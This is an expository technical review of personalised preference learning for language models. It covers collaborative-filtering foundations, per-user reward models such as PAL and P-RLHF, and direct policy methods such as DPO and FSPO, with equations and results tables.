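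Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, proved that this recovers the scores themselves under certain assumptions. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the comparisons are a random sample. Each user's scores sum to zero, which settles the arbitrary zero point. No single score may be too large, since a table that is zero except for one user's strong opinion about two items would be almost impossible to recover from a random sample. For $n$ comparisons in total, the squared error is then at most proportional to

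$$\frac{r\,d\log d}{n},$$

where $d$ is the average of the number of users and the number of items. The same rate holds for tables of numerical ratings, so working from comparisons costs little. Lu and Negahban checked the formula only in simulations, with 100 to 250 users, as many items and rank 4. The errors for the different sizes fell on roughly the same curve once they had rescaled the number of comparisons as the formula prescribes.

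Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, asked how many comparisons each user must supply for accurate predictions. They also assume Bradley–Terry choices, and that no combination of user and item appears too often in the sample. With $d_1$ users and $d_2$ items, the answer is about

$$r\left(1+\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)$$

comparisons per user, multiplied by at most the squared logarithm of $d_1+d_2$. They prove that no method can manage with fewer than this in general, apart from the logarithmic factor. The formula is easy to understand by counting unknowns. Each user has $r$ weights, and the items have $r\,d_2$ numbers between them, which the $d_1$ users share the work of estimating. For rank 4 and 1,000 items, the formula gives 404 comparisons per user with 10 users, 8 with 1,000 users and about 4 with 100,000. These are rates of growth and not recommended sample sizes,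 because the constants are unknown and the squared logarithm for 1,000 users and 1,000 items is about 58. The guarantee also concerns the average over users, so it allows large errors for a few unusual people.

The approach can also be used without the Bradley–Terry model. Gunasekar and Koyejo (2016), in *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings*, later fitted low-rank tables to the order of preferences alone, without assuming how the scores produce the choices.

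Park and colleagues also tested a faster version of their method on real film ratings, converting each person's ratings into all the comparisons they imply. The baseline, fitted in the same way, was a single ranking for everyone. The table shows a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top ten films on each user's list. In the last column, the personal model had only as many comparisons per user as there were ratings.

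| Dataset | Ratings per user | One ranking for all | Personal, all comparisons | Personal, fewer comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 20 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| | 50 | 0.750 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| | 100 | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| MovieLens 10M | 20 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| | 50 | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.721 |
| | 100 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.725 |
| Netflix | 20 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.682 |
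| | 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.711 |
| | 100 | 0.766 | 0.801 | 0.739 |

With 20 ratings per user, which imply up to 190 comparisons, the single ranking was better on all three datasets. With 100 ratings, the personal model was clearly better. With 100 comparisons, the personal model was barely ahead on the smaller MovieLens dataset and still behind on Netflix, even though Park and colleagues had picked the pairs with the largest rating differences.

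The model has no separate item offsets, and its penalty shrinks each user's vector towards zero rather than the population average, which may be part of the problem. A model with a population term might have done better at 20 ratings, but Park and colleagues did not test one.

### Lessons for reward models

Koren's main conclusion from the contest was that accurate offsets mattered at least as much as advances in modelling. In *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*, Bell and Koren (2007) removed what they call global effects from the ratings before comparing users or films. A factor model does not strictly need this step, since its vectors can also represent offsets. Feuerverger and colleagues list an RMSE of 0.9167 both for a factor model with global effects removed first and for one without, and Koren's later models learned offsets and vectors together. So the order of training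 matters less than having a good population model for the personal part to correct.

**The more data a user has, the more weight it should get.** Netflix users had rated 209 films on average, but five had rated more than 10,000 each and many had rated fewer than five. In the simplest version of his offsets, Koren added up a user's deviations from the expected ratings and divided by the number of ratings plus 10. This is the shrinkage formula with $s^2/\tau^2=10$. A user with five ratings gets an offset of one third of their average deviation, and a user with 90 gets nine tenths. For film offsets, he added 25 instead of 10. A fixed ridge penalty has a similar effect if the loss is a sum over the user's comparisons. Averaging the loss for each user instead makes the penalty count as much for a user with 500 comparisons as for one with five.

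In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2010), Koren tried giving older ratings less weight because tastes change, but predictions were best when ratings were not discounted by age. Although tastes did drift, discounting old ratings removed more useful information than noise. A model with explicit terms for change over time worked better.

**It helps to have several people judge the same items.** If only one person judges an item, nobody else's answers help to determine its vector. Park and colleagues' formula reflects this, since the number of comparisons needed per user rises with the ratio of items to users. *Nonparametric Preference Completion* (2017) depends on overlap even more plainly, because it predicts a choice by a vote among similar users and flips a coin if no suitable user can vote. Among the language-model datasets, Community Alignment has this overlap and PRISM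 has almost none. The 2025 method CoPL relies on such overlap to relate users to one another.

**New users need separate treatment.** Koren and colleagues call this the cold start problem and consider it the main weakness of collaborative filtering. The contest did not test it, because everyone in the test sets also had ratings in the training data. Neither did Rendle and colleagues, who held back one item from each user, or Park and colleagues, who dropped users with too few ratings. The standard remedy, shown in Cara's example, works only if the new user's tastes are some combination of the dimensions already learned. Koren and colleagues also suggest starting from attributes such as age or postcode, but Houlsby and colleagues found that user features made predictions worse on all four of their real datasets.

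**Offline accuracy is not the same as benefit to users.** Koren's best offsets were more accurate than a commercial recommender but could not personalize recommendations. Still, Koren cites evidence that even small reductions in RMSE can noticeably improve the top few recommendations. RMSE counts every rating equally, whereas a customer sees only those top recommendations. The test data also cover only films that people chose to rate, so they do not show how much a customer would have liked a film that only the new system would have suggested. Finding out requires showing people the recommendations.

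### When the items are new text

Netflix films had about 5,600 ratings each on average, enough to estimate a long vector for most of them. A language model's response is usually new, and only one person may ever judge it. The possible responses cannot all be rated in advance because, as Bose and colleagues point out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion texts of just two tokens.

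The item vector must therefore come from the text. In the simplest version that Bose and colleagues describe, a pretrained reward model turns the prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a long list of numbers $e(x,y)$, and a trained matrix $A$ reduces this to a short vector. The score for user $u$ becomes

$$s_u(x,y)=p_u^\top A\,e(x,y).$$

If $e(x,y)$ has 4,096 entries and the short vector has five, $A$ has 20,480 entries, however many responses people judge. Two 2025 methods, LoRe (from Bose and colleagues) and PReF, build on this idea. The sample sizes of Park and colleagues don't apply directly here, because they depend on the number of items in a fixed table.

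Computing the vector from the text solves the cold start problem for items, because a new response has a vector immediately, while a new film has none until someone rates it. But a film's vector is learned from ratings, so it can reflect anything that makes people rate the film differently, even something nobody could name. A vector computed from text is limited to what the pretrained network represents. If two responses differ in tone and the network gives them nearly the same $e(x,y)$, every user's scores for the two will be nearly the same, no matter how many comparisons people supply. Training more of the network can help, but it adds many more shared parameters.

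A recommender uses its scores to pick from a fixed catalogue, so an error can at worst promote the wrong film, whereas a policy can exploit a reward model's errors by writing new text.

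## A learned vector for each user, 2023 to 2024

A reward model can compute a response's vector from its text, so only the user's vector, called the user embedding, has to come from a table with a row for each person. The rows usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts a person's row whenever it uses one of their comparisons. The model's designer must decide how the embedding affects the score and how to handle a new user, who has no row.

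### Four ways to condition a score on a person

Write $e(x,y)$ for the backbone's features of a prompt and response, and $p_u$ for the embedding of user $u$. One option is to join the two lists of numbers end to end and pass the result through a small network:

$$r_u(x,y)=v^\top\max\big(0,\;A\,e(x,y)+B\,p_u+c\big).$$

The $\max$ sets negative entries to zero, and the model needs this or another nonlinearity to personalise. In a purely linear network, the embedding would add the same amount to every response's score, and that amount would cancel when two responses were compared, like the user offset in the Netflix models. With the $\max$, the embedding can switch parts of the network on and off, so that length, for example, can raise the score for one user and lower it for another.

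Another option uses the fact that a language model converts each token of text into a vector before processing it. The designer places $m$ learned vectors for the user ahead of the prompt:

$$r_u(x,y)=r\big([\,t_{u,1},\dots,t_{u,m},\,x,\,y\,]\big).$$

The user's tokens can then influence how every layer of the backbone processes the response. Li and colleagues use this method in P-RLHF, which the next section covers. It requires more storage and computation. Ten tokens of 4,096 numbers each come to 40,960 numbers per user, and scoring one response for 1,000 users takes 1,000 runs of the backbone. If the embedding enters after the backbone, one run is enough for all 1,000 users, and only a small final calculation differs between them.

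The inner product from the previous section is the simplest choice:

$$r_u(x,y)=p_u^\top\psi(x,y),$$

where $\psi$ reduces the backbone's features to a short vector. More of a feature that the user likes is always better.

Some tastes have a best amount instead. In a model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, each person has an ideal point $a_u$ in the same space as the items, and the reward falls with distance from it:

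$$r_u(x,y)=-\lVert f(x,y)-a_u\rVert^2.$$

If $f$ measures length in hundreds of words and a user's ideal is 2, a 200-word answer scores 0, while answers of 100 and 300 words both score −1. An inner product with length as its only feature would always favour either the shortest or the longest answer.

The two models are closer than they look. Expanding the square gives

$$-\lVert f-a_u\rVert^2=-\lVert f\rVert^2+2a_u^\top f-\lVert a_u\rVert^2.$$

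The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The first term doesn't depend on the user, so it acts as a population reward. Only the middle term, an inner product, is personal. If the network scales every $f$ to length one, the first term is constant too, and the two models make identical predictions.

### PAL: ideal points as mixtures of prototypes

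Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, built a reward model on ideal points. Learning a separate point for each person would take many comparisons per person, so PAL (short for pluralistic alignment) learns $K$ shared points, called prototypes, and places each user somewhere among them. In the version called PAL-A, the reward for user $i$ is

$$r_i(x,y)=-\lVert f(x,y)-f(a_i)\rVert^2,\qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,q_k,$$

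where $q_k$ is the $k$-th prototype and the weights $w_{i,k}$ are non-negative and sum to one. All users share the prototypes and the mapping $f$, typically a two-layer network on top of a frozen backbone. Each user has only the $K$ weights, of which $K-1$ can vary freely.

A user's ideal point in PAL-A is the same for every prompt. PAL-B makes it a function of the prompt:

$$r_i(x,y)=f(y)^\top z_i(x),\qquad z_i(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,g_k(x).$$

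Each shared network $g_k$ maps a prompt to the ideal response of one prototype. The same weights can therefore describe someone who wants one line in reply to a factual question and several pages in reply to a request for a story. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, the later conference version, recommend PAL-B as the default, because PAL-A can take more engineering effort to reach similar accuracy. Moving the sum to the front gives

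$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,f(y)^\top g_k(x),$$

so PAL-B is a weighted average of $K$ reward functions, a form that several methods of 2025 also use.

Each training step draws a random batch of comparisons from all users, computes each user's current ideal point, and checks whether the chosen response is closer to that point than the rejected one is. It then adjusts the mappings, prototypes and weights together.

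Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the model can only place a user's ideal point between the prototypes. In one dimension, for example, suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 2 and two responses are at 2.2 and 3. A user whose true ideal is 3 prefers the second response, but the model can place their ideal no higher than 2, so it predicts that they prefer the first. More comparisons from this user can't correct the error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user arrive.

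### What PAL gained from its prototypes

A PAL model with one prototype is a population model, because every user's weight on it is 1. Comparing it with models that have more prototypes therefore shows what the individual weights add. On a trimmed version of the Reddit summary comparisons, Chen and colleagues found that PAL predicted 59.3% of seen users' held-out choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so personalisation added at most 0.4 percentage points. P-RLHF scored 61.7% with a 6-billion-parameter model, whereas PAL trained 594,000 parameters on top of a frozen text encoder with 105 million. These accuracies are dated, because the backbones were weak by later standards. The comparison between one prototype and several is more informative, because only the number of prototypes changed.

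PAL did far better when the experimenters built disagreement between users into the data. For the Pick-a-Filter dataset, they tinted pairs of generated images and assumed that one group of users liked red tones and the other blue. PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. In another test, each simulated user had an assigned interest, such as art or mathematics, and said whether they agreed with statements about it. With enough comparisons, accuracy approached 100% once the number of prototypes matched the number of interests.

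PAL can evidently find groups when they exist, but the Reddit labellers may not have formed any, because Stiennon and colleagues had trained them to a common standard. The original images behind Pick-a-Filter had the same problem, since people agreed on 94% of the training pairs that more than one person had judged. On those images, PAL scored 71.1% against 71.9% for a much larger reward model, which is evidence of efficiency but only weak evidence of personalisation. In simulations with few comparisons per user, extra prototypes could make predictions worse.

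### A shared representation with individual heads

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, studied the inner-product design. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A shared function $\psi$ reduces $d$ backbone features to $k$, and each user has a head $\theta_i$, a vector of $k$ numbers:

$$r_i(x,y)=\theta_i^\top\psi(x,y).$$

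Unlike PAL's weights, the entries of a head can be negative, and only the head's length is limited. The model can therefore represent a user who dislikes a feature that everyone else likes. The algorithm fits $\psi$ and all the heads together by maximum likelihood. For a new user, it freezes $\psi$ and fits only that user's head.

If $\psi$ is linear, sharing it across $N$ users reduces the number of parameters from $Nd$, for separate linear reward functions, to $dk+Nk$. With $N=1{,}000$ users, $d=4{,}096$ features and $k=5$, that is 25,480 parameters instead of 4.1 million.

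Park and colleagues also bound how much worse a policy trained on the estimated reward is than the best policy for that user. Suppose every user, old or new, supplies $n$ comparisons. For a linear $\psi$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for a new user simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{d}{N}\right)}.$$

With 4,096 features, the bracket is about 5.1 for 1,000 seen users and 1.04 for 100,000. Beyond 100,000, adding users hardly reduces the error, and only more comparisons from the new user help much. No method can guarantee an error below about $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ of the best possible.

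Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for PAL-A with a linear $f$. For a new user with $m$ comparisons, the excess error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

where $D$ is the length of the backbone's feature vector. The number of prototypes determines how much a newcomer has to supply, which is encouraging, since $K$ can be small. The first term is less so. With 1,000 features it becomes small only when there are well over a million seen users. Upper bounds of this kind are often very pessimistic, and PAL worked in simulations with a few hundred users.

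The guarantees of Park and colleagues depend on a diversity assumption, which requires the seen users' heads to spread across all $k$ directions. If no seen user cares whether a response is formal, their choices contain no information about formality, and nothing in training pushes $\psi$ to represent it. A new user who does care then cannot get an accurate head. Allowing negative weights removes PAL's restriction to the space between prototypes, but new users' heads are still limited by what the seen users care about.

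The experiment was much narrower than the theory, using only the five Reddit labellers with the most comparisons and 5,373 training comparisons from each. On Llama 3 8B, individual heads predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward model (p < 0.006), provided that training also adjusted the upper 30% of the backbone's layers. Training only a final linear layer did worse, which suggests that the frozen features did not capture everything that distinguished the labellers.

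A variant with two clusters also beat the single model. It assigns each user to whichever cluster's reward function best explains their choices, so a company would need only one policy per cluster. More clusters fit individuals better but leave less data for each cluster. Few products could collect 5,000 comparisons from one person. All five labellers were also in the training data, so the experiment did not test the procedure for new users.

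### Three routes to a vector for a new user

New users can be given a generic vector, such as the average of the seen users' vectors. This requires no comparisons from new users and no additional computation for each one, but a given response then gets the same score for all of them. That score may suit none of them if the seen users form clusters.

The second route is to freeze everything else and fit the newcomer's vector by gradient descent on the usual reward-model loss, as in Cara's example in the previous section. With an inner product, this is a logistic regression with a handful of unknowns, and the backbone processes each response only once. With user tokens, every fitting step has to run through the whole backbone.

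Chen and colleagues compare these two routes, although they present their work as a comparison of methods. They used Reddit summaries with simulated preferences, where a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one.

| Model | Seen users (%) | Unseen users (%) | Vector for unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9 | 55.4 | None |
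| P-RLHF | 91.0 | 55.3 | Generic |
| PAL-B, frozen backbone | 79.5 | 74.7 | Fitted to 10 comparisons |
| PAL-B, trained backbone | 92.8 | 91.6 | Fitted to 10 comparisons |

The larger PAL model beats P-RLHF by 1.8 points on seen users and by 36 points on unseen ones. Nearly all of the 36-point lead must come from PAL's ability to use the ten comparisons, which a generic vector cannot reflect. The task was also about as easy as personalisation can be, because the users fell into two groups with opposite tastes and PAL, with two prototypes, had to estimate only one number for each new user.

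Fitting a user's vector becomes less reliable as the vector gets longer. In the test with assigned interests, Chen and colleagues found that new users needed more comparisons when the model had more prototypes. A ridge penalty that pulls the vector towards the population average helps when a user has made few comparisons. PAL starts a new user's weights at random values, but the average would be a better starting point for someone who has made no comparisons.

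The third route is an encoder, a network that reads a person's comparisons and outputs their vector:

$$p_u=\mathrm{Enc}\big(\{(x_j,\,y_{c,j},\,y_{r,j})\}_{j=1}^{n}\big).$$

Variational preference learning (VPL), from 2024, uses an encoder that takes a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over vectors. Most of the data and computation go into training the encoder, which requires many users with several comparisons each. After that, producing a vector for a new user takes one pass through the encoder and no optimisation.

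An encoder may output a vector that does not fit the choices it was just given, whereas gradient descent optimizes that fit directly. This is most likely when a new user's comparisons differ from those in training. An encoder can also confuse a user's preferences with the topics they ask about. Someone whose five comparisons all concern tax returns may get a vector typical of people who ask about tax returns, which is not much use when they ask for a poem.

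### Separating the person from the situation

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) designed an encoder for this problem in *EpiPersona*. They distinguish a person's lasting persona from the episode, meaning the current conversation and what the person wants from it. In their example, one user making a decision at work and another shopping online both prefer short, direct answers, and the model should recognise the same persona in both.

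A language model first processes each of the user's past comparisons, with an instruction to infer what kind of person would make that choice, and outputs a vector instead of text. A second step compresses these vectors and replaces each result with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors shared by all users. This replacement can erase small differences between users. The resulting list of entries is the user's persona. The reward model then takes the persona, the current prompt and the response as input, so the same persona can affect the score differently in different situations.

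Training adds two terms to the usual reward-model loss. One keeps the compressed vectors close to their codebook entries, and the other encourages the model to use all the entries, because it might otherwise assign every user to the same few.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on unseen users from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, using two sizes of Llama as the backbone. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

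| Model | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 56.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| EpiPersona | 60.2 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |

EpiPersona has the highest accuracy in every column, but the margins are small. The 95% intervals extend up to 1.8 points either way on PRISM and more than 5 on Arena, and EpiPersona's intervals overlap VPL's in every column. EpiPersona clearly beats the population model only on PRISM with the smaller backbone.

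It is harder to tell whether the codebook holds lasting traits. No term in the loss penalises an entry for recording a topic, but a user's past comparisons and the choice to be predicted come from different conversations, so knowing the old topic helps only if the user returns to it. The best evidence comes from a variant that writes a description of what the user wants in the current episode and passes it to a language model judge. When the new conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, the variant's accuracy fell by 0.043, compared with 0.178 and 0.144 for two methods that summarise each user in words. Removing the codebook from this variant lowered its accuracy on PRISM from 59.4% to 57.6%, though the intervals for these two figures also overlap.

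## Training the language model directly on each user's choices, 2024 to 2026

A reward model only scores text, so a developer with one for each user still needs a way to get the language model to write what that user likes. Reinforcement learning can do this, but it would take a separate training run for every user. Since 2024, several groups have instead trained a single language model on all users' comparisons, without a separate reward model, and included information about the user in its input.

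### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method (DPO) starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning, a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

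$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

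and substitute it into the goal, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The expectation in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, and $\pi_0$ writes each half the time. The best policy writes the better response 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 88% of the time with $\beta=0.5$, where the penalty is weaker.

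Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and its starting point:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

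This is the usual reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change when the current policy ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

A policy trained in this way is also a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability after training and its probability before. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every Bradley–Terry reward function has an equivalent of this form. If the policy's probabilities also depend on the user, the implicit reward is a per-user reward.

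### P-RLHF: a few learned tokens for each user

Li and colleagues made the policy depend on the user by placing learned vectors ahead of the prompt, the user-token design described in the previous section. Their framework, P-RLHF, has two main versions. In the first, user $i$ has the embedding

$$e_i=e_0+o_i,$$

where $e_0$ is a generic embedding shared by everyone and $o_i$ is the user's own offset. This resembles the split between the population mean and individual deviations in a hierarchical model, although the loss has no term that pulls the offsets towards zero.

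The second version is meant for large numbers of users. All users share $K$ embeddings, and each user has $K$ weights that combine them. With $K=10$ and the token sizes from the previous section's example, this cuts storage from 40,960 numbers per user to ten, plus 409,600 shared numbers. Either version can also include a written description of the user, which the model reads along with the learned tokens.

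The training loss, called P-DPO, uses every comparison twice. Write $h_u$ for the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss when the policy receives the embedding of user $u$, and $h_0$ for the same expression with the generic embedding. The loss is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(h_u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(h_0).$$

The first term fits the model to the person who made the choice. The second trains the generic embedding on everyone's choices, which gives the model a reasonable default for people who aren't in the training data. Li and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight ($\alpha = 0.5$) in their first two experiments.

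The first experiment used the ten Reddit labellers with the most comparisons, but replaced their real choices with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. With the generic embedding, its summaries were about as long as those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

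The empty summaries are the correct solution to the problem as posed. If a user is certain to pick the shorter summary, the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model must be infinite, so the shortest possible text has the highest reward. The training data contained no empty summaries, and Li and colleagues count the result as successful extrapolation. The result is also a warning, because a real person who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. An ideal-point reward could represent that preference, but finding the ideal length would require comparisons that include summaries that are too short.

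The second experiment had six simulated users, in three pairs with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. GPT-4 made their training choices and also judged the models' responses to 50 new instructions. P-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 91% of cases on average. In 70% of cases, it also beat the starting model when that model's prompt stated the user's true preference, which P-DPO had to infer from choices alone. Because GPT-4 both made the choices and judged the results, the test shows that P-DPO can recover GPT-4's idea of six simple preferences.

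### P-DPO on PRISM

The third experiment used the real participants of PRISM and started from Llama 3 8B. The P-DPO and ordinary DPO models also both received each participant's demographic details and stated preferences as text. GPT-4o then played each participant and chose between the two models' responses.

| Version of P-DPO | Win rate against ordinary DPO (%) |
|---|---|
| Generic embedding plus offset | 64.5 |
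| 10 shared embeddings | 61.8 |
| 100 shared embeddings | 65.8 |

These figures come from 76 conversation turns by 20 people, so sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way. Li and colleagues also counted a tie as a win for both sides, so even two identical models could score above 50%. Ten of the 20 people were unseen users, for whom P-DPO had only the generic embedding and the text, so learned personal tokens can't explain any advantage it had with them.

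A version that received no text about the user won 51.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on the same 20 people, and 65.4% on a larger sample of 70 people and 256 turns. The larger sample is better evidence, but the judge was still a language model. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o can imitate a known person. It picked a participant's favourite 40.1% of the time after seeing four of that participant's conversations. Guessing would score 25%, and the participants' own consistency was 68.8%.

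Kirk and colleagues also had the participants themselves choose between models, without knowing which was which. Shown first responses from four models, participants picked P-DPO's in 31.8% of trials and that of a model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled choices in 28.5%. P-DPO therefore won 53% of the trials in which one of these two was picked, far less than GPT-4o's judgments would suggest. Participants rated whole conversations with P-DPO 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

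### FSPO: reading a user's past choices

P-DPO has to be trained on a person's comparisons before it can adapt to that person. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a policy to use comparisons given in its prompt. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model is trained on many users so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

Each training step samples a user, a few of that user's comparisons to serve as examples, and one more comparison. The model is given the examples and learns to favour the chosen response in the remaining comparison. The examples change each time the same user is sampled. Singh and colleagues tried the DPO loss but mainly used a variant called IPO. The DPO loss keeps falling slightly as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, whereas IPO penalises any departure from a fixed gap.

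In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user before it writes the response. Training makes the model more likely to write descriptions that are closer to the true one.

This kind of training requires many users with consistent tastes, so Singh and colleagues simulated them. For their main task, answering everyday questions such as requests for recommendations, they generated 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and region. Sampling several responses to the same question produced near-copies, with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical. They therefore had models list different viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each, which lowered the similarity to 0.71 when they used several models.

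The personas were initially too vague to determine most choices. When a persona did not determine a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a sentence to the persona that would justify the same choice next time. The average entropy of repeated choices fell from 0.64 to 0.13, roughly the difference between a 66-to-34 split and a 97-to-3 split. The simulated users are therefore easy to learn from, but far more consistent than people.

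The table shows how often GPT-4o, given the persona, chose each model's response over that of Llama 3.2 3B, the starting model. Both the questions and the users were new.

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model with the user's comparisons in the prompt | 63.2 |
| VPL | 67.3 |
| Population model trained with IPO | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 |
| Starting model given the true persona | 90.9 |

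Much of the gain over the starting model did not come from adapting to the individual user, since the population model reached a win rate of 72.4%. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one comparison from the user, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four. It exceeded the population model's rate only with eight.

Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO on 50 real people. Each made choices on nine questions, then compared FSPO's response with another model's on 11 more. They preferred FSPO to the starting model 68.2% of the time, and to a model trained to imitate the preferred responses in the synthetic data 72.3% of the time. The researchers kept the responses similar in length and format, which removes two common sources of bias. However, neither comparison model was the population model trained with IPO, which had done best among the alternatives on simulated users, so the study does not establish how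 much of the preference for FSPO was due to personalisation.

FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices when used as a reward model on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a population model. This 21-point gain is much larger than EpiPersona's gain over its own population model on PRISM, which was at most 3.6 points. Singh and colleagues report the FSPO result in one short paragraph that doesn't explain how they selected the examples or formed the comparisons, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

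### Work since FSPO

No direct successor to FSPO has repeated its test on real people with a population model for comparison. Two studies from autumn 2026 address parts of the method. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces GAP-DPO, a method for choosing training pairs. A training step on one pair moves the policy's parameters in a direction that may raise or lower the user's expected satisfaction. GAP-DPO selects pairs whose update direction agrees with the gradient of the user's utility, and generates new pairs after each pass through the data. On benchmarks of personalised writing, it matched users' style and preferences better than standard DPO variants did. However, it requires an explicit measure of each user's utility, so it again needs something like a per-user reward model.

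*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) tested a form of meta-learning that needs less compute because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged and learns only the instruction for summarising a user. The learned instruction was no better than a handwritten one. In predicting a user's ratings, 20 retrieved examples of their past ratings gave an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.425 for a written summary. The difference was not significant on a categorisation task. A short description apparently loses details such as how generously someone rates. FSPO avoids some of this loss because its policy reads the comparisons as well as the description.

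### What a separate reward model is good for

Training the policy directly saves compute when responding because the model writes only one response per prompt, while best-of-n with a reward model writes $n$ responses and discards all but one. P-DPO adds ten tokens to the input, but FSPO's eight comparisons add some 4,000 words if responses average 250 words. A written description of the user is shorter, and the system can store it and reuse it for every prompt.

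P-DPO, as Li and colleagues use it, handles new users poorly because it gives them all the same generic embedding. A developer could instead fit a new user's tokens, or only their $K$ weights, but this takes far more computation than fitting a vector for a reward model that ends in an inner product. FSPO doesn't require any fitting for new users.

A separate reward model is also easier to inspect and reuse. Developers can check its accuracy on a person's held-out choices before it influences any text, compare two users' scores for the same response, and keep it when they replace the policy. DPO's implicit reward allows the first two checks, but computing it requires running both the trained policy and the model it started from, and the learned tokens only work with the model they were trained on. Users can read and correct FSPO's descriptions, but the descriptions can be vague. For a simulated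 travel blogger, the model described someone who values human connection, nature and personal growth, but did not mention that she travels and writes about it.

*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) combines the two routes. It fine-tunes a small set of extra weights on each user's text and treats the log-ratio of the personal model's probabilities to the original's as an implicit reward, which then guides the choice of words. The users have supplied examples of what they like but no rejected responses, so the method samples several responses, treats the one with the lowest implicit reward as rejected, and trains further with DPO.

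### When better scores do not produce better text

The argument for keeping a reward model depends on the assumption that a more accurate one leads to better responses. Even for population models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

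In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about per-user models. They considered reinforcement learning for every user to require too much compute and best-of-n to be too slow, so they used reward-guided decoding. At each step, this method takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted reward.

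They first checked whether this combined score ranks a person's chosen response above the rejected one. On Reddit summaries, the Kendall's tau correlation between a reward model's own accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. A tau of 1 means both measures rank the methods in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. At 0.31, the two measures agree on the order of about 66% of pairs of methods. The comparison included only eight methods, so the correlations are rough. LoRe did well on both measures, with accuracies of 83% and 81%.

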